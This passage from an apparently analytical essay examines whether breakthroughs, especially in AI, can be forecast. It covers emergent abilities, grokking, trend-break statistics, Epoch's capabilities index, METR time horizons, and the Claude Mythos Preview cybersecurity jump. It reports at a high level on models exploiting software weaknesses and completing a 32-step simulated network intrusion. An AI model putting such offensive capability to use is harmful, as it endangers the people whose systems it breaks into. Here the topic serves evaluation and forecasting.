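
A sign is least useful to a forecaster when it appears just as often without a jump as before one, because seeing it leaves the chance of a jump unchanged at 2%. Korzekwa's boring explanation, that technology in general was accelerating from about 1700 until around 1950, implies something close to this.

Suppose the percentage growth rate of some performance measure rises steadily, doubling every 50 years. If we count progress in doublings of performance, the 25 years before any date contain 41% more progress than the 25 years before that. A historian who chose dates at random would therefore find the same acceleration before them as one who chose the dates of famous inventions.

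This kind of acceleration can't be the full explanation, because a smooth curve has no plateaus. It also can't easily explain cases after 1950, such as the superconductors of 1986 or the gain in protein contact prediction in 2014, where a small advance ended a plateau and much larger ones followed. These cases show that the sequence can happen without general acceleration, but they don't show that it is common, because they are well known only for what followed.

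A proper test needs a comparison group of ordinary dates. For each breakthrough, a researcher could pick several years from the same decades, in the same or similar series, when no breakthrough was about to happen. The researcher would measure progress in the 20 years before each breakthrough and each ordinary date, relative to the longer trend, and count how often it passed a level fixed in advance. If it passed that level as often before ordinary dates as before breakthroughs, there would be no pattern to explain. If it did so less often before ordinary dates, their rate would be the false-alarm rate needed to apply Bayes' rule.

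Measurements would be a safer guide to earlier progress than a historian's judgement, because anyone who knows the laser was invented in 1960 will look harder for progress in lamps before it. The measurements would also have to come from a source that didn't choose technologies for their potential to show a sudden jump. Nobody would have compiled 2,400 years of data on light intensity if the laser had not been a candidate for one.

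If notable advances came before 80% of breakthroughs and 50% of ordinary dates, the test would need only about 40 independent examples of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AI Impacts' 38 trends would be a start, though they aren't a neutral sample.

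## Which measurements give early warning

A warning sign is most useful when it rarely appears without a breakthrough, as the Bayes example showed. Nobody has counted how often the signs below give false alarms across a fair sample of technologies. But we can usually work out what would cause a false alarm, and there is enough data on AI since 2023 to test several of the signs.

### Partial credit

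Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% barely changes the final score, while later improvements of the same kind look like a leap. Short tests hide even more of the early progress, because a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts.

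Scoring each step of a task can therefore reveal progress long before the overall success rate rises noticeably. If a model's error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every year, it will complete half of its 20-step tasks after about two and a half years. But a small error in forecasting accuracy per step becomes a large error in forecasting the success rate. A forecast of 95% accuracy per step, give or take 3 points, means a success rate anywhere from 19% to 67%.

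Researchers have argued about how much of the apparent suddenness of AI progress comes from this kind of scoring. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described dozens of *emergent abilities*, shown on tasks where small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They wrote that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models alone.

In their reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they instead counted the corrections needed to fix a model's answer to a sum, GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size.

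One objection is that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. That's fair, but it doesn't show that the jump was unpredictable. A 2024 result from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues is harder to answer. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until a model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even when they used smooth scores. Partial credit therefore showed no progress on these tests before that point.

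A smooth measure can also cause false alarms. A model may get better at nineteen steps of a twenty-step task but never manage the twentieth, or it may learn what an answer should look like without learning to find it. If researchers choose the measure after the jump, they are open to the old objection that some measure will always make progress look gradual.

### Progress inside the network

Sometimes a network changes internally without any visible change in its outputs. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2022 that small networks trained on arithmetic can memorise all their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly start getting the new ones right. They called this *grokking*.

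In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network, which had learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. It did this by turning the numbers into waves of a few particular frequencies. The researchers measured how well the network would have done at earlier points in training using only those frequencies. This measure improved for thousands of training steps before the network's answers to new problems did. Those answers suddenly improved when the network discarded what it had memorised.

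This does give advance notice, but the researchers needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to look for. A forecaster could apply the method to a new network only if that network solved the problem in a way somebody had already worked out. Nobody understands large language models well enough to use the method to forecast an ability such as proving theorems.

### Predicting abilities before they appear

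A better test of any of these ideas is to predict a model's performance before training it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict its success rate on a set of programming problems. Shengding Hu and colleagues let small models try each problem until they succeeded, so that even very rare successes counted, and then predicted a larger model's programming score almost exactly.

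In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues took small models that couldn't yet do a task and trained them directly on examples of it. This extra training makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples are used, the weaker those models can be. The researchers extrapolated this trend back to zero examples and could sometimes predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fourfold each year, so this method gives roughly a year's notice when it works.

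Many such predictions fail. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that performance followed a simple predictable trend on only 39% of the tasks they examined. Schaeffer and other colleagues gave one reason in 2024. A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one, and those for the wrong options are harder to predict. All these methods assume that the next model will be a larger version of the last, so in 2022 they would have given little warning of reasoning models, which were trained differently.

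### A component approaching a threshold

The best warnings so far came from two kinds of measure. Some were approaching a level that someone could calculate, such as the range of Soviet missiles. Others had a link to the final result that researchers understood, such as contact precision in proteins. But a component can improve quickly towards its threshold and then stop before reaching it.

In nuclear fusion, for example, the fuel burns by itself only if the product of its density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat passes a known threshold. From around 1970 to the late 1990s, this product doubled roughly every two years in tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that hold the fuel with magnets. It came within a small multiple of the threshold and then hardly improved for two decades, mainly because the next machine was enormous and expensive. A forecaster who extended the trend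 in 1997 would have expected ignition within a few years, but it came in 2022, in a machine that used lasers instead of magnets.

Companies have begun to publish component measures for AI that does AI research, but nobody knows the threshold for a breakthrough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

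Success also varied a lot by type of work: agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete all three without help about 7% of the time. A forecaster should therefore watch the weakest kind of work most closely, because improving the monitoring score to 100% would raise that chance only to about 9%.

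### A break in the trend

Korzekwa's pattern suggests watching for a record that starts to move after a long lull. To test whether a trend has really changed, a statistician can compare a single straight line with one that bends:

performance = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time, τ is the date of the bend, b is the old yearly gain and c is how much the yearly gain changed. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the statistician has to charge for the extra freedom. Two common scores do this:

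n × ln(average squared error) + penalty × number of parameters

where n is the number of observations. The penalty is 2 in the Akaike criterion (AIC) and ln(n) in the Bayesian one (BIC), and the model with the lower score wins.

A small acceleration takes more observations to detect than a large one. Suppose a measure has been rising by 8 points a year, with a new record every three months, and records scatter around the trend by about 3 points. If the rate rises to 15 points a year, a forecaster who already knows the exact old trend and the date of the possible change needs four more records, or a year, to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate rises only to 10, the forecaster needs nine records, or more than two years. Real forecasters know neither the old trend nor the date exactly, so they need longer.

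Checking many trends produces false alarms. Testing 20 independent series at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of finding at least one break even if nothing has changed. Real breaks are also common. Progress restarted after a plateau at least a dozen times across the eleven technologies Heninger studied, and he didn't check how many of those restarts came before a famous advance.

### Several teams at once

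Another possible sign is separate teams closing in on the same invention, as Whittle and von Ohain did with the jet engine. Both had experimental engines running in 1937, two years before the first jet aircraft flew. Someone who knew about both would have had good reason to expect jets soon.

Chance can produce a lot of duplication, though. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. On average, 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one and 264 get two or more. So of the apples that anyone reaches, 42% have more than one hand on them, even though none was riper than the others. Potter found more than one success or near miss for 38% of his inventions, which on its own is therefore weak evidence that inventions come when their time is ripe. (The number of people per apple is arbitrary, so the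 close match means little.)

Teams can also converge on a mistake. In March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Within weeks, groups at Texas A&M and Georgia Tech reported supporting evidence. Georgia Tech withdrew its result days later, after finding that its neutron detector was reacting to heat. The two groups were not independent, because both had heard the announcement and knew what they hoped to see.

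In AI, companies hire each other's staff and hear each other's rumours, one of which prompted OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Convergence is more useful after a first success than before it. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first. Those releases were good evidence that the method would keep working and that fast progress would continue, though they came too late to warn of the breakthrough itself.

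### Predicting important papers

Some researchers have tried to predict breakthroughs from citation records. In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (2021), James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system called DELPHI. It treats papers, authors and journals as a network and learns which early changes around a paper come before lasting influence. They trained it on 42 biotechnology journals from 1980 to 2019. They designed it to identify papers that will later rank in the top 5% for centrality, a measure that gives more weight to links from well-connected papers.

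In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies. That is the share of successes it flagged, so it doesn't show how often a flagged paper succeeds. If a field publishes 20,000 papers a year, flagging the top 5% selects 1,000 papers, and very few of those start a new technology.

Critics also worried about the inputs, which include measures of the authors' earlier success. If funders followed such a system, established scientists would get more money, produce more and seem to confirm its predictions. And centrality reflects attention within science, which isn't the same as usefulness.

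Later systems predict which ideas scientists will combine. Mario Krenn and colleagues held a competition in 2021 using about 64,000 concepts from AI papers. In 2024, Xuemei Gu and Krenn extended the approach to predict which new combinations would attract many citations. The best results in both had an AUC above 0.9, which means that if you pick one pair of concepts that later succeeded and one that didn't, the system ranks the successful pair higher more than 90% of the time.

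Even that is weak for rare events. Suppose a system catches 90% of papers that will awaken after a long sleep and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. At van Raan's rate of 1 in 2,700, it would flag about 150 papers for each one that awakens. Such a system might still be a good way to choose what to read, as long as nobody assumes that a flagged paper is likely to awaken.

In AI, many of the closest precursors appeared only about a year before the breakthrough, which left little time for citations to build up. Companies also no longer publish much of their best work.

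### Did AI speed up in 2024?

The broadest public measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests (*benchmarks*). Epoch AI publishes it because single benchmarks soon become too easy. The index assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values of all three that best fit the known scores. Epoch then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, which fixes the units.

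Epoch AI analysed models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that the best score rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch's summary rounds to a 90% acceleration. The result is based on 17 record-setting models. Resampling the data gave a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times and put the date of the change between March 2023 and August 2024.

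Adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. This is moderate support, but Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and counted the date as a single parameter. For trends that jump rather than bend, some statisticians recommend counting a date found by searching as three parameters. Under that rule, the AIC would still be slightly lower with the bend, but the BIC would be lower for the straight line.

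Later work makes the speed-up more convincing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a given date and tested how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup companies haven't trained models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that showed a speed-up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers.

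The April date is not good evidence of an early sign before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch's first analysis forced the two lines to meet, so if scores jumped in September, the bend had to come earlier for the second line to reach the higher level.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In Epoch AI's data for a September 2026 update, the record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose 3.5 points in less than four months, still without reasoning models. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, added 6.6 points in September and another 6.0 in December.

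This fits Korzekwa's pattern, with a plateau, a modest advance and then a bigger one three months later. But nobody could have seen it at the time, because Epoch didn't build the index until 2025. The margins of error for the early models are also about 4 points either way, so the modest advance could be mostly noise. GPT-4's long lead may be due more to when OpenAI chose to release its next model than to the technology.

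### The Mythos Preview jump

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at breaking into software. People disagreed about how big an advance it was.

| Estimate | Area | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 7 (range 3 to 13) |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cybersecurity | 0.75 (could be 2.6) |
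| Anthropic's index | General | 5 to 7 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General | 1 to 2 (range −1 to 4.5) |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?* was written a month earlier, when fewer were available. Part of the difference between the two reports comes from there being two versions of the model. Some testers had an early version about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while partners received a much stronger one in April.

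The two analyses also disagree about particular tests. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview was exactly on trend at 83%, as the strongest evidence against a big jump. Epoch thinks CyberGym had almost no room left to show improvement, because flawed questions keep even a perfect model well below 100%. Much of the jump in Epoch's estimate comes from harder tests, including the new ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch's estimate is probably the better one, though its range is wide because there is little data.

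Seven months is far below the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts uses, but it mattered because the previous trend was so fast.

A cyberattack needs a weakness in the software and a working way to exploit it. Epoch found that earlier models were already good at finding weaknesses. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. But it was far better than its predecessors at exploiting weaknesses, which had been the missing part. In May, the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed was 262% above the 2025 average. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to find them, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the model's ability and how much from the spending.

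The clearest public sign before Mythos Preview was an earlier model's partial progress through a simulated attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had reached step 28 in its best attempt. A forecaster who followed the steps could have expected a complete attack soon, although the last four might have been much harder than the rest. However, the network lacked active defenders, and nobody had a comparable public measure for the harder exploits where the jump was largest.

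The trend in cybersecurity scores is the best available record of what people had reason to expect. Scores had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025, and Epoch estimates that this line would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026.

### Why Anthropic's general estimate was higher

Anthropic applied Epoch's method to its own data, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group. Few scores connect the internal and public data, so the two indices aren't directly comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more long programming tasks, at which Mythos Preview was especially good, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics.

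The comparison group matters at least as much. Anthropic drew its trend using only its own models, which had been behind the best models from other companies. A model that catches up with competitors looks like a leap on its own company's trend, even when it is ordinary progress for the industry. When *How good is Mythos?* converted Anthropic's score to Epoch's scale and compared it with models from all companies, the lead shrank to 1.6 months.

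Todd also reports that Anthropic set the scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its recent scores too high. This error can't explain a lead measured in months, because stretching a scale stretches the trend and the jump equally. It would matter only to people who compared points on the two indices.

Release dates add another month or two of doubt. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by their public release, but Mythos Preview by its announcement. Companies often have a model for months before the public does, so this makes Mythos Preview look early.

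Anthropic's test for a change in trend shows that a single new model is weak evidence of how much progress has sped up. Its figures imply that progress sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and by a factor of 4.28 if it changed with Opus 4.6, released the following February. The estimates differ so much because there is very little data after either date.

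Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, the result of an unusually large training run, the start of faster progress on long tasks, or a sign that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, but Todd cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

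Todd suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Measured against the trend line in Epoch's September update, GPT-5.5 Pro was about six weeks ahead in late April, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was about two weeks ahead in June. No later model had beaten Fable 5 when the data ended in August, so Mythos Preview was probably not the start of a faster general trend.

### Tasks too long to measure

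METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task the models can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and give the same tasks to a model. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is one half, not the length of time the model works.

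The method needs the model to fail enough of the tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The longest task in the set takes about 30 hours, and few others are close to that length. For example, if a model succeeds at five of eight very long tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

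The top of METR's range is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. When Epoch launched its index, one doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points, so 2.7 doublings take nearly a year at the recent pace of 14 points a year. METR's result is therefore too imprecise to distinguish a model that is on trend from one that is six months ahead.

METR's estimate is also of little use for judging the forecasts. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, using the relation between general capability scores and time horizons in 14 reasoning models. Todd used Anthropic's index in a similar way and got about 40 hours. Donahue's number matches METR's, but METR gave 16 hours as a minimum, and both forecasts are well inside the range.

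New tests also stop being useful quickly. ExploitBench was one of the tests that revealed the jump in April, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it by the autumn, so it can't measure any further progress. To notice the next jump, a forecaster needs to have harder tests ready before any model can pass them, and to keep paying for them while every model scores zero.

### Points without a natural size

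A deeper objection is that none of these scales measures capability in units of a fixed size, the way metres measure length. Nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on Epoch's index is the same improvement as going from 140 to 150. Epoch says the steps should in theory be equally impressive, but the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in its formula, and other curves might fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently.

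The choice of scale can greatly change how large an advance appears. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, METR's time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Measured in hours, that was a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. On Epoch's index, the same update was a gain of 5 points, or about four months of progress. The models rank in the same order on both scales.

This weakens the evidence for a speed-up in 2024. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around then, and one critic of these indices calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Epoch's formula can correct for that only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape. METR's measure has a similar break where its tasks change from very short to longer ones. Both measures could therefore bend at about the same time because of how they were built, so their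 agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML's steady trend fits both this explanation and Epoch's.

Measuring how long others took to match a model avoids the problem, because it only compares the order of scores and needs no unit of capability. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview at 160 to 161.5 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 just 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. By this measure, its general lead was very short. But the lag can be measured only after someone has caught up, so it helps to judge past jumps and not to predict new ones.

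A single number also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives the model 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch's own work to the two models that top the index. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

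Epoch's overall trend has predicted later scores quite well. The September update, which used records only up to June, projected a score of about 166 for mid-September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166. That same autumn, AI began to solve the most famous problems in mathematics, partly with models that the public index didn't cover. The overall index stayed on trend and gave no particular warning of this.
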